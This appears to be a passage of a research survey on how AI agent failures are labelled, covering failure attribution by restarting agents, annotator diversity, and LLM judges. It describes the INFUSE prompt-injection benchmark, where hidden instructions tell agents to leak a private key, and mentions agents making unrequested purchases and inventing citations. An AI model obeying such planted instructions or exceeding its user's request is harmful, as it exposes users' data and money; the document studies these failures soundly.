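Xu and Gao (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. In 310 of 311 runs by a text-game agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the planted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, scored 99.7% at locating the error. GPT-4.1, which read the runs, scored 58.8%. Small models trained on these labels reached nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning for the later steps.

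The better method can also differ between runs with planted errors and runs that failed naturally. On a benchmark that mixes the two, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the current step tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. The classifier was better on planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) and worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%), so which method scores higher overall depends on the proportion of planted errors in the benchmark.

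### Restarting the agent

Natural failures need a different kind of check. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run, lets the agent continue, and counts the step as a cause if the run then succeeds. This comes close to making the correction that Who&When's annotators only imagined. But a language model's choices vary between attempts, so the agent might have succeeded without the replacement. When Luan and colleagues reran whole tasks without correction, the original failure recurred in only 68% of attempts. *Repairs for Whom* (2026) adds that a repair may work for one agent but not for another that takes over the same run.

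In an October 2026 study, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted agents many times from points within their own failed runs, without correcting anything. They estimated the prefix value, which is the agent's probability of success if it continues from a given point with its remaining steps. If hₜ is the history of the run up to step t, the loss at that step is

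drop at step t = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

Suppose researchers restart the booking agent ten times from each of five points:

| Restart point | Successes out of 10 | Prefix value | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 6 | 0.6 | – |
| After opening the booking | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After misreading the date | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| After promising a refund | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After cancelling | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

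The drops add up to 0.6, the agent's chance of success at the start. Most of that chance disappeared when the agent misread the date. A small chance remained until the cancellation because the agent occasionally rechecks the date before acting. The promise to the customer was a mistake, but it did not change the chance of success.

The study applied this method to 47 failed runs by a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, all from tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. Each run needed 331 restarts on average. Four LLM judges, two of them near-duplicates, labelled the first mistake in each run. The researchers then measured the prefix value before and after 95 of the labelled steps. The value did not fall at 64 steps, fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at only four.

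One person with a software-engineering background labelled 30 of the same runs. The researchers had measurements for ten of the steps this person chose, and the value did not fall at five of them. With a weaker agent, the value did not fall at 63% of the judges' labels, so the main result does not depend on one agent.

In one run, the agent had to fix a layout bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. When restarted from the end of step 5, it succeeded in nine of 32 attempts. At step 6 it began searching in the wrong part of the code, and none of the 32 restarts from the end of that step succeeded. Three of the four judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The human annotator chose step 20, and the fourth judge chose step 49.

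### What the missing drops mean

Noise may explain some of the missing drops. The researchers used at least 16 restarts on each side of a labelled step, enough to detect a drop of about 0.3 but not much less. A real drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would look like no drop, or even a rise, about a third of the time. The human result is even weaker, because five out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%, and all ten labels come from one person.

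The judges also placed many labels too early or too late. Of their 162 labels, 67 came before the largest drop in the agent's chance of success, often at something that looked like a mistake but didn't lower that chance. Another 43 came after the chance had already fallen close to zero.

Even so, the labels were better than random guesses. On average, a random step and its immediate neighbours accounted for 4% of a run's total loss. The figure was 16% for the steps the best two judges labelled and 14% for those the human labelled.

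The larger difficulty is that prefix values compare a step with what this agent usually does from that point, while Who&When labels compare it with a correct action. If the booking agent misreads the date nine times out of ten, its chance of success is already at most 0.1 before it looks at the booking. Misreading the date can then lower the value by no more than 0.1, although reading it correctly might make the run succeed every time. Habitual mistakes therefore cause only small drops in value, even though they may be the ones a developer most wants to fix.

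A large drop can also occur at a step that the annotators' rule doesn't count as a mistake. The judges and the human looked for an action that was "wrong given the evidence available to the agent at that point". In the Matplotlib run, the search at step 6 was harmless in itself, but the idea behind it caused the damage. In 81% of the runs, the largest drop came at a step where the agent only read something, and an annotator who applied the rule perfectly would pass over many of these steps.

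The same rule also requires the error to contribute directly to the failure, and the measurements do count against the labels on this point. If an agent succeeds as often after a step as before it, the step probably did not make failure more likely, unless the agent nearly always makes that mistake. Two of the judges also reported a first mistake in eight of ten *successful* runs, while the human did so in one. The study is therefore good evidence against reading a label as the step that caused the run to fail, but it does not refute the weaker claim that the agent made a mistake there.

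In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for as much as half of the total drop in the agent's chance of success, which fell gradually over many steps. Restarts cannot reliably identify one step in these runs either. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. A single label for a gradual failure is arbitrary, even if every annotator chooses the same one.

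Which standard is better depends on how the label will be used. A program that decides when to restart a run needs the agent's actual chance of success. In a calculation based on the measured values, restarting at the point they indicated raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the point a judge labelled lowered it by three to eight percentage points. The calculation favours the measured values because it assumes that they never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. But in 240 real restarts from the points those values indicated, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

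A developer who wants to correct an agent's behaviour needs to know what would have happened if the agent had acted properly. *TrajAudit* tested its human labels by correcting the labelled step and letting the agent continue. The result supports the claim that the labelled step contributed to the failure, but correcting a different step might also have prevented it.

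## Who the annotators are

Labels for whether an agent's apology to a customer was adequate, or whether an unrequested purchase did any harm, may depend on whom the researchers ask. Rerunning the agent cannot settle these questions, although it can test whether a labelled step contributed to a failure.

Most of the annotators described so far are graduate students, benchmark authors or agent researchers. The argument that such uniform pools distort a benchmark has three premises:

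1. Labels depend partly on who assigns them.
2. People in the pool differ systematically from relevant people outside it.
3. The benchmark makes a claim about more people than its pool represents.

If all three hold, the labels are biased for that claim.

Disagreement alone does not establish a systematic difference. Suppose airline staff disagree with agent researchers about as often as the researchers disagree with one another, and in no particular direction. Adding staff to the pool would then leave the average label unchanged. But if staff lean one way, leaving them out causes a bias. Let *w* be their share of the people the benchmark claims to speak for:

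bias = w × (pool's rate of "unsafe" labels − missing group's rate)

If *w* is 0.3, and the missing group would call 40% of runs unsafe where the pool calls 20% unsafe, the bias is −6 percentage points, because a representative pool would call 26% unsafe. Under majority vote, however, a group that loses the vote on every run changes the label distributions but none of the final labels.

The bias also depends on the claim. Annotators need to be diverse to support the claim that "users would be satisfied with 40% of these runs", but not to support "six researchers judged 40% of these runs successful".

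*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) uses the term "perspectival homogenization" for choices that unjustifiably exclude or weaken relevant disagreement. The definition is limited to relevant disagreement because annotators differ in many ways that have no bearing on the label, for example when the question is whether a booking still exists.

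There is good evidence that labels depend partly on who assigns them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation. In one, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. In another, Black and female respondents gave responsible-AI values a higher priority than AI practitioners did, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on AI researchers. Neither finding concerns agents. Earlier sections showed that individuals often label agent runs differently, but it is not yet known whether groups do too.

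Groups of annotators can differ in expertise, in affiliation (whom they work for) or in demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity. Each kind of difference needs its own test, because six annotators of different ages from four countries may still all be web-agent researchers.

### Six web-agent researchers

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four agents on tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts who research web agents labelled the runs. For each run, they answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. They discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed on a label.

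A second annotator labelled only the GPT-4o agent's runs on the WebArena benchmark, which make up at most 100 runs, or under 8% of the collection. The two annotators' success labels matched 89.3% of the time. If both annotators labelled about 42% of the runs successful, as the final labels do for this agent, kappa is about 0.78.

This is good agreement, but it may not hold for the other agents, the other four benchmarks or the question about side effects. Both labels also came from the same small team, so the figure cannot reveal assumptions the whole team shared.

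Those assumptions matter because Lù and colleagues used the experts' labels to challenge the benchmarks' official scores, which come from rule-based checks:

| Agent | Success according to experts | Success according to official checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (no visual tasks) | 17.0% | 13.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL scores higher than GPT-4o on the official checks, but GPT-4o scores nine points higher when experts judge. Lù and colleagues conclude that the checks severely underestimate what agents can do. In some cases the experts are plainly right. One task asks for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The check accepts only the bare name, so it rejects a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, which a person can recognise as correct without any special background.

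### Eight rejected successes

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, rechecked some of these labels in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They sampled 30 runs that the experts had labelled successful and that had ended within the step limit. Applying their own guideline, they rejected eight of the 30 labels (27%). If the sample was random, the 95% interval is about 14% to 44%.

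The 27% is a share of recorded successes, not the share of all failures that the experts passed. The published figures imply that the experts counted about 295 successes among the 1,106 runs in the test set. If the same rejection rate applied to every success that ended within the step limit, about 69 of the 295 would become failures, and the experts would have passed roughly 8% of the true failures.

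Even so, the effect on the benchmark's main conclusion could be large. The official checks passed about 197 runs, 98 fewer than the experts. Without the experts' 69 doubtful successes, the gap would shrink to about 29. The checks might still reject many good runs, because their total includes some runs that the experts failed. The checks passed 56% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. Excluding the doubtful runs would raise that figure to 73% if the checks had rejected all 69, but would leave it at 56% if the checks had passed them at the same rate as the experts' other successes.

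The two teams defined success differently, so a rejected label is not necessarily a mistake. The AgentRewardBench experts judged whether the agent's actions achieved the goal, and recorded side effects separately. Rosset and colleagues wrote their guideline for their own benchmark, CUAVerifierBench, which counts a run as successful if a reasonable user would consider the task done. The guideline allows small discrepancies such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not invented facts or unrequested purchases. If an agent buys the right laptop but adds an unrequested warranty, the run is a success with a side effect in AgentRewardBench and a failure for Rosset and colleagues.

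Side effects may explain only some of the eight rejections. The experts marked them in 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%), a rate that would give about two in a sample of 30. The number could be higher if side effects are more common in successful runs, because an agent that achieves little may also do little damage. Ordinary errors probably explain some of the other rejections, since most runs had only one reader.

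To separate errors from differences in definition, new annotators could apply the *original* guideline to the eight runs. Any label they reject was probably an error, and any they confirm reflects the guideline. They should also relabel some recorded failures, because relabelling only successes can only lower the success rate, just as Dong and colleagues' audit of recorded failures could only raise it.

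The case is weak evidence for the argument about uniform pools. The two teams differ in guidelines and aims as well as affiliation, since Rosset and colleagues were building a strict automatic verifier. Both teams study web agents, so the dispute arose within one profession. A more precise definition of success might have resolved it, but a more diverse pool would not have.

### Authors and outsiders

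Comparing the labels of a benchmark's authors with those of outsiders can reveal whether the authors' closeness to the tasks affects their judgement.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, made such a comparison. They study whether agents base their actions on information they are allowed to use. In their example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice. A trusted directory gives Alice's address, while an untrusted note names someone else. For each decision, such as the choice of recipient, annotators label every piece of context:

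- "valid" if the agent may rely on it and it supports the correct action
- "invalid" if the agent may not rely on it and it suggests a different action
- "neutral" for other usable context
- "excluded" for ambiguous material or fixed instructions

The author team labelled all 450 tasks, which produced 10,800 labels. Three outside annotators with PhD-level training then labelled 2,400 of the same items without seeing the team's answers. Their consensus matched the team's labels 78.9% of the time.

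Whether that is low depends on how well the outsiders agreed with one another. Liao and colleagues report 67.1% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.608. These figures are consistent only if 67.1% is the share of items on which all three outsiders agreed. Two of them would then agree about 78% of the time.

A fourth outsider labelling the same items would probably match the majority of the other three on 78% to 84% of them. The lower figure applies if disagreement is concentrated on a few very hard items, and the higher one if it is spread evenly. The author team's 78.9% is within this range, near the bottom, so the comparison gives little reason to think that the authors had a distinctive view.

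Liao and colleagues rightly call the 78.9% descriptive rather than a measure of accuracy, since the outsiders could be wrong too. But they kept their own labels for the main analyses. In one of these, they deleted valid and invalid context to see how the agents' actions changed. In 2.4% of comparisons, the agent erred only when the valid information was missing and the invalid information remained. The team did not rebuild these tests from the outsiders' labels, and the published interval of 2.1% to 3.0% accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of annotators.

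The outsiders also worked from the authors' guide and had similar academic training. The study is a useful test of independence from the authors, but it provides little evidence of how people with different expertise would label the items.

### Knowing the work

Expertise matters most when a non-expert annotator cannot see the error. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) studied 225 runs in which several agents worked together on industrial maintenance, for example by reading sensors and writing work orders. They distinguish five types of hallucination, which they define broadly as thoughts or actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's role does not support.

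An annotator can detect a factual hallucination by comparing a claim with the data in the same step. Procedural hallucinations, in which the agent skips, reorders or invents a required step, are "invisible without knowledge of the prescribed workflow", according to Badave and colleagues, and made up 38.5% of the failures they identified. For example, someone who has worked at a refund desk may know that staff must check a ticket's fare class before promising anything. A computer-science student might read a run in which the agent skipped that check and not notice the omission.

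Reviewers from two institutions labelled the runs without seeing the verdicts of an LLM judge. The reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of runs and the judge in 79.1%, with a kappa of 0.456 between them. These figures imply that the judge alone flagged 36 runs and the reviewers alone flagged 12. The 36 runs could be false alarms by the judge or procedural errors that the reviewers missed. Counting the reviewers as correct assumes, without testing it, that they knew the workflow well enough.

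Using an academic and an industrial pool can help to test this, but only if both label the same runs. Otherwise, a higher rate in one pool could mean that its reviewers were stricter or that its runs were worse. The results from the four people who checked iOSWorld are ambiguous in the same way. Even if both pools label the same runs, a difference between them would not show whether expertise, training or loyalty to an employer caused it.

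When the knowledge annotators need is written down, researchers can often give them the workflow document instead of recruiting different annotators. Recruiting practitioners is more useful when the rules are unwritten or applying them takes experience.

### Does a group have a view of its own?

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a way to measure whether members of a group label alike. It compares two kinds of agreement:

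- **In-group agreement** is the agreement among members of the group, for example as Krippendorff's alpha.
- **Cross-group agreement** is the agreement between members and non-members. A version of alpha called cross-replication reliability measures it by comparing only pairs of people from different groups.

The Group Association Index (GAI) is the ratio of the two:

GAI = in-group agreement / cross-group agreement

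Suppose refund-desk staff and agent researchers label the same runs. If agreement is 0.60 among the staff and 0.40 between staff and researchers, the index for staff is 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, which means the staff share a view that the researchers do not. If both values were 0.40, the index would be 1, and knowing that someone works at a refund desk would not help predict their labels. An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with one another, so the group has no common view.

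A small group can have a high index by chance. To check for this, Prabhakaran and colleagues randomly reassign the demographic profiles among the annotators, keep the labels fixed, and recompute the index many times. If few of the shuffled values are as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. They also report which results remain significant after correcting for testing many groups.

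The index does not show *how* a group's labels differ, so readers also need to know how often each group chose "unsafe". Because it is a ratio, it can also be high when agreement is low both within the group and across groups. In a dataset of offensiveness ratings by 4,309 people from eight world regions, the highest index was 2.2, for raters over 50 from the region that the dataset calls the Sinosphere. Their in-group agreement was only 0.137 and their cross-group agreement was 0.061.

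### Chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, made such comparisons possible for chatbot safety. In its conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the part with the most balanced pool, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. In a second part, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

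Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their index to the 350 conversations. Neither age nor gender made a significant difference alone. Among racial and ethnic groups, only Latine raters had a significant index (1.14). Larger differences appeared when they combined race and gender:

| Group | Raters | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
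| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The nine white men agreed with one another partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the dataset as a whole. A pool of only similar men would therefore report fewer unsafe conversations, and adding more such men would not correct this.

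However, these groups are small, and only the index for White men remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. In-group agreement is also low throughout the table. Even in the most cohesive groups, two members often disagreed, so a single White man or Latine woman could not represent the group.

### Generated images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, tested demographic differences with a larger pool. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompts and the images AI models generated from them. The 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Raters from 20 to 30 of these groups scored each image on how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

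The table shows how likely a rater from one group was to give a higher score than a rater from another. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Who gave the higher score | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z, compared with Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but they are small, and the one between generations is negligible. They also shrink when raters estimate other people's reactions, so the wording of the question affects how much the makeup of the annotator pool matters.

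Some groups defined by both race and generation again showed larger effects. Black raters had an index of 1.12 overall, but 1.39 in Generation Z, 1.30 among millennials and only 1.06 in Generation X.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated how much this could change final labels. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then compared the averages. Of the 450 images chosen to test for bias and stereotypes, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups would each probably flag 24 to 28 that the other raters would pass, or about 5% to 6%. A shift of this size would hardly affect a comparison between a very safe model and a dangerous one, but it could matter if two models had similar scores or if the benchmark was meant to detect bias.

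These rates probably overstate the effect for ordinary images, because the team chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. Those raters, who were trained in safety policy, missed many of the biased images that the diverse pool considered harmful. An agent benchmark whose few annotators all follow one guideline is in a similar situation. But Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' demographics, so the gap could be due to training, background or both.

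### From chat and images to agents

Neither DICES nor DIVE contains agent runs. The agent benchmarks described earlier commonly use pools of three to nine people, which are too small to compare demographic groups. On this evidence, the view that annotators' demographics change agent benchmark scores is an inference from other kinds of material.

This inference is also risky because the results differ even between chat and images. White men had the highest index of the combined groups in DICES (1.26), but their index in DIVE was 1.02. White women had an index of 0.75 in DICES and 1.14 in DIVE, while Black women had almost the same index in both (1.13 and 1.12). The tasks, scales and recruitment differed, so there is no reason to expect either pattern to reappear in labels of refund requests or shell commands.

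What probably does carry over is that the pool matters more for some questions than for others:

| Label for an agent run | Whose judgement could change it |
|---|---|
| The booking still exists | Nobody's, if the record is complete |
| The agent skipped a required check | People who know the procedure |
| The cancellation broke the refund policy | People who know how the airline applies the policy |
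| The side effect was serious | People who would bear the cost |
| The apology was adequate | Customers with different expectations |

Demographic diversity is most likely to matter towards the bottom of the table, where no record or policy settles the answer. DICES and DIVE collected judgements of this kind.

### Facts and written policies

Defenders of small expert pools can reply that most agent benchmarks measure behaviour that can be judged against a written rule. If company policy forbids a cancellation, an agent that makes one has broken the policy, even if the customer sympathizes with the agent. A prescriptive guideline, which tells annotators to apply a single standard, is the right tool for such labels. This is a good argument against requiring demographic diversity for them, because adding annotators who apply their own idea of a fair refund would make the labels a less valid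 measure of policy compliance.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can be useful on complex factual questions as well as subjective ones, because people with different knowledge can notice different evidence. For example, whether a test rejects valid solutions is largely a factual question, but someone who maintains the project might see a flaw that the Python developers who screened SWE-bench Verified missed.

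The people who write an annotation guideline decide what counts as harm before anyone applies it. Annotators can follow the guideline perfectly and still miss a kind of harm that its writers never considered. Consulting a wider group on the guideline may achieve more than adding annotators later.

### What a demographic group can tell us

Demographic categories are a crude way to find people with relevant views. Munir and colleagues criticise datasets that reduce identity to a few broad categories, and the results for Asian women show the risk. Their index in DICES was 0.54, which suggests that they had no common view. DIVE separated South Asian and East Asian women, whose indices were 1.15 and 1.05. Other differences between the datasets may explain the higher figures, but the single category in DICES could also have hidden two groups with different views.

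Fazelpour and Fleisher add that belonging to a marginalised group is not the same as having the knowledge its members may gain from experience. For a customer-service benchmark, someone who has disputed a refund with an airline may contribute more than someone who merely belongs to an under-represented age group. It makes sense to recruit for relevant experience first, then check whether labels also differ by demographic group.

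Small average effects can still matter if they all shift labels in the same direction, but the figures from DICES and DIVE do not support treating one person as representative of a group. A pool with one member from each of six groups might look diverse, but its labels would mainly show how six individuals differ. How many people each group needs is a separate question of sample size.

### Diversity and competence

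Adding people who cannot do the task makes labels worse, whatever their background. Suppose three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right 97% of the time. If someone who guesses at random replaces one of them, the majority vote is right only 90% of the time, the same as one competent annotator. This problem occurs in practice, as about 15% of the original raters in DICES did poor work.

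It is difficult to exclude careless annotators without also excluding those who hold a different view. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, propose two tests for people who score harm on a scale. A higher score from a competent rater should mean that serious harm is more likely, and the rater should tend to score serious cases above mild ones. These tests help distinguish raters who respond to severity but score cautiously from those whose scores have little to do with the content.

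Both tests need a reference for what counts as serious. Mishra and colleagues use either the labels of raters trained on a policy or the scores of the other crowd raters. Either choice favours a particular view. A careful rater who consistently disagrees with the policy can score as badly against the trained raters' labels as someone who clicks at random. Selecting raters by this score could therefore remove the differences that a diverse pool is meant to capture.

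The undisputed control items that Fleisig and colleagues mention avoid this problem. They are easy to write for agent runs, which contain many facts that do not depend on anyone's values, such as the purchase date in the booking record. If an annotator answers these items correctly and still disagrees about the harm, carelessness is unlikely to be the reason.

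## Labels from a single source

Even competent annotators add little if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose an airline uses five language models to label a run in which its agent cancelled a protected booking. If the agent's polite confirmation leads all five to label the run a success, the five labels provide no more information than one would.

Two annotators are independent here if one annotator's error on a run does not make the other's error more likely. Working separately prevents copying, but their errors may still be linked if they share a guideline, a profession or, if they are models, much of their training data. Even annotators with nothing in common may both miss a violation deep in a long log because it is hard to find.

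### What a panel is worth

The cost of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose *n* annotators make errors of the same typical size, and *r* is the correlation between any two annotators' errors. Averaging their labels then reduces random error only as much as this number of independent annotators would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges with r = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

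Correlated errors also make majority votes less accurate. If five judges are each wrong on 20% of runs and their errors are independent, their majority is wrong on about 6%. If they instead all give the same verdict on 60% of runs and judge the rest independently, with each judge still wrong 20% of the time in both groups, the correlation between their errors is 0.6 and the majority is wrong on about 14% of runs.

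The formula covers only random error, not a bias that all the annotators share.

### One person

When one person supplies every label, there is no second opinion to compare them with. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it invent more references. The models produced 40,840 citations, too many to check by hand, so databases and an LLM judge with web access labelled them. Naboulsi, the sole author, supplied every human label used to check that process. The study was careful in other ways, and Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, statistical models and exclusion rules before querying any model.

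In the first check, the automatic labels matched Naboulsi's on 96% of 50 citations. But 88% of those citations were real, so labelling every citation "real" would have matched four fewer, a difference that chance could explain. A second check used 150 citations, with many more fabrications. After weighting, the automatic labels were right 71.9% of the time, compared with 54.6% for labelling every citation "real".

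The second check also found that the judge had not examined citations that the databases had confirmed, and that only 12 of the 20 confirmed citations in the sample had the right label. Naboulsi then had the judge re-examine 6,852 confirmed citations. The study's main result was that asking for citations increases fabrication much more in assistants than in raw models. The correction raised this difference from 33.5 to 47.8 percentage points, which shows how useful one careful annotator can be.

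Whether a cited work exists is mostly a factual question, so a second person would probably agree with many of the labels. Other labels depend on a rule that counts a real work with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. Naboulsi set and applied this rule, so the study can't show whether other people would apply it the same way. A second person could test this by labelling the same 150 citations. Naboulsi acknowledges the lack of a second annotator as a limitation.

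### One model checked against one person

Nearly all the labels in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* come from one annotator, the language model GPT-OSS-120B, which labelled 947,383 steps. The only other annotator, a person, labelled just the 56 steps discussed earlier. Kappa on those steps was 0.30 for all categories together, 0.43 at best, and zero or negative for some categories.

| Behaviour | Steps marked by the person | Steps marked by the model | Kappa |
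|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 18 | 0.14 |
| Evaluating | 7 | 9 | −0.16 |
| Using memory | 13 | 0 | 0.00 |

The person found memory use in 13 steps and the model found none, more likely because they applied the category differently than because either made repeated mistakes. One person and one model are too few to show which interpretation is unusual. If a second person agreed closely with the first, the model's labels would probably be wrong, but if the two people disagreed, the category would probably be unclear.

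The paper uses these labels to measure traits of language models, including how "planful" and how "deliberate" they are. Random errors partly cancel over many steps, so comparisons between models could still be valid despite a low kappa. The paper also kept only features that gave similar results in two random halves of each model's runs on a task. However, GPT-OSS-120B labelled both halves, so if it counts every "let me check" as planning, the mistake will appear in both and make the feature look stable.

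Models that score higher on the planful trait also succeed at more tasks (a correlation of 0.38). This is some outside evidence that the trait may capture something useful, but it does not show that the trait measures planning.

### One judge and a panel of three

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a single judge with a panel, using labels from three people. It tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the files, web pages and program output they read. A typical attack tells a coding agent to send a private key to a stranger. GPT-4o-mini labels every run, and a run counts as compromised if the hidden instruction influenced what the agent did or decided. Merely noticing or quoting the instruction doesn't count.

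For the human check, three annotators labelled 219 runs without seeing any judge's verdict. Every run received at least two labels, and kappa between annotators was 0.851. Nguyen and colleagues then compared the human consensus with GPT-4o-mini's verdict alone and with the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | GPT-4o-mini alone | Majority of three judges |
|---|---|---|
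| Kappa with the human consensus | 0.527 | 0.918 |
| Compromised runs it caught | 60% | 95% |
| Its "compromised" verdicts that were right | 71% | 93% |

GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs that people considered compromised. This is a serious weakness, but the sample exaggerates it. Nguyen and colleagues chose 100 of the 219 runs because the three judges had disagreed on them, so one judge was outvoted in each. If the majority is usually right and each judge is outvoted equally often, this selection alone would give GPT-4o-mini about 33 errors. It appears from the published figures to have made 39 in total. In a larger set of 2,996 runs, the judges disagreed on only 9.1%, so GPT-4o-mini's error rate across the benchmark is probably much lower than in the sample that people checked.

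It is unclear whether GPT-4o-mini labels too many or too few runs as compromised. It labelled fewer runs compromised than people did in the human check (23.7% against 27.9%), but slightly more than the panel's majority did in the larger set (19.5% against 17.6%). Nguyen and colleagues warn that estimates for the whole benchmark need to account for how they chose the runs.

The panel's advantage over GPT-4o-mini is still real. The panel's figures imply five errors in about 150 runs, while GPT-4o-mini's figures cover about 215 runs. If those 150 runs are among the 215 and GPT-4o-mini also made only five errors on them, it must have been wrong on 34 of the other 65, which is very unlikely.

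INFUSE's published scores, however, come from GPT-4o-mini alone, so the panel's kappa of 0.918 does not validate them. The rankings are more reliable than the scores, because the three judges put the tested models in similar orders (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.95). GPT-4o-mini is also one of the tested models. Compared with the other two judges, it was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards models from its own family than towards the rest, which could affect close comparisons.

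A single judge may also label the same run differently on a second pass. When GPT-4o-mini labelled 388 runs again, 90.2% of its verdicts stayed the same. Judges can drift during a project, too. In the fake-citation study, the judge labelled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated but 49.1% of the next 7,500, although the mix of material had barely changed. Naboulsi could not establish the cause.

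### Why agreement between judges does not reveal shared errors

INFUSE's judges agreed with one another on about 94% of runs, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.83. This could mean that they are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong on a share *e* of runs. With two possible labels, two judges disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

share of runs with disagreement = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

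The average pair of judges disagreed on about 6.1% of the 2,996 runs. Very different combinations of accuracy and correlation fit that figure:

| Error rate of each judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 1.1 |

Only a comparison with the correct labels can show which row is closest to the truth. Nguyen and colleagues ran their human study for this reason, noting that agreement between judges would not reveal a bias they all share. But the paper does not report how often two judges were wrong on the same run, which is needed to estimate *r*.

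The choice of runs also makes shared errors harder to find. When all three judges make the same mistake, they agree, so those runs cannot be among the 100 chosen for disagreement and could appear only among the other 119, which were sampled at random. In the study of false claims by cooperating agents, three capable judges did share an error, all counting accurate reports of a teammate's error as hallucinations.

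A different kind of check is more likely to expose shared errors. INFUSE also uses scripts that check for concrete traces of an attack, such as a changed credential. Their results differed from GPT-4o-mini's on 10.8% of runs, and Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 of these disagreements. When only GPT-4o-mini flagged a compromise, the agent had usually begun to follow the attacker without leaving the expected trace. When only the script flagged one, the agent had usually done something harmless that matched the pattern.

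### When annotators see the verdict

Human labels can lose their independence as well. Rosset and colleagues measured this effect in CUAVerifierBench, the dataset they built to test their automatic verifier of web-agent runs. Annotators from an outside company labelled 106 runs, with two people on each. Without seeing the verifier's output, they first judged whether the agent had succeeded. They then saw the verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

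| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between verifier and human labels | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Raw agreement between the two people | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Kappa between the two people | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Runs with the final human label "success" | 29 | 17 |

The last row, derived from the published error rates, shows that the agent's success rate fell from 27% to 16% although none of its runs had changed.

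Annotators changed 34 of their judgements (16.6%). In 31 cases, the verifier had reported a failure and they changed their judgement from success to failure. Two other changes also brought them into agreement with the verifier, and one went against it.

One explanation is that the verifier showed the annotators evidence they had missed. It searches every screenshot for evidence relevant to each requirement, which is tedious for a person. One annotator described a task to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so the annotator trusted its choice, but a cheaper car was visible in the results, as anyone can confirm from the screenshot.

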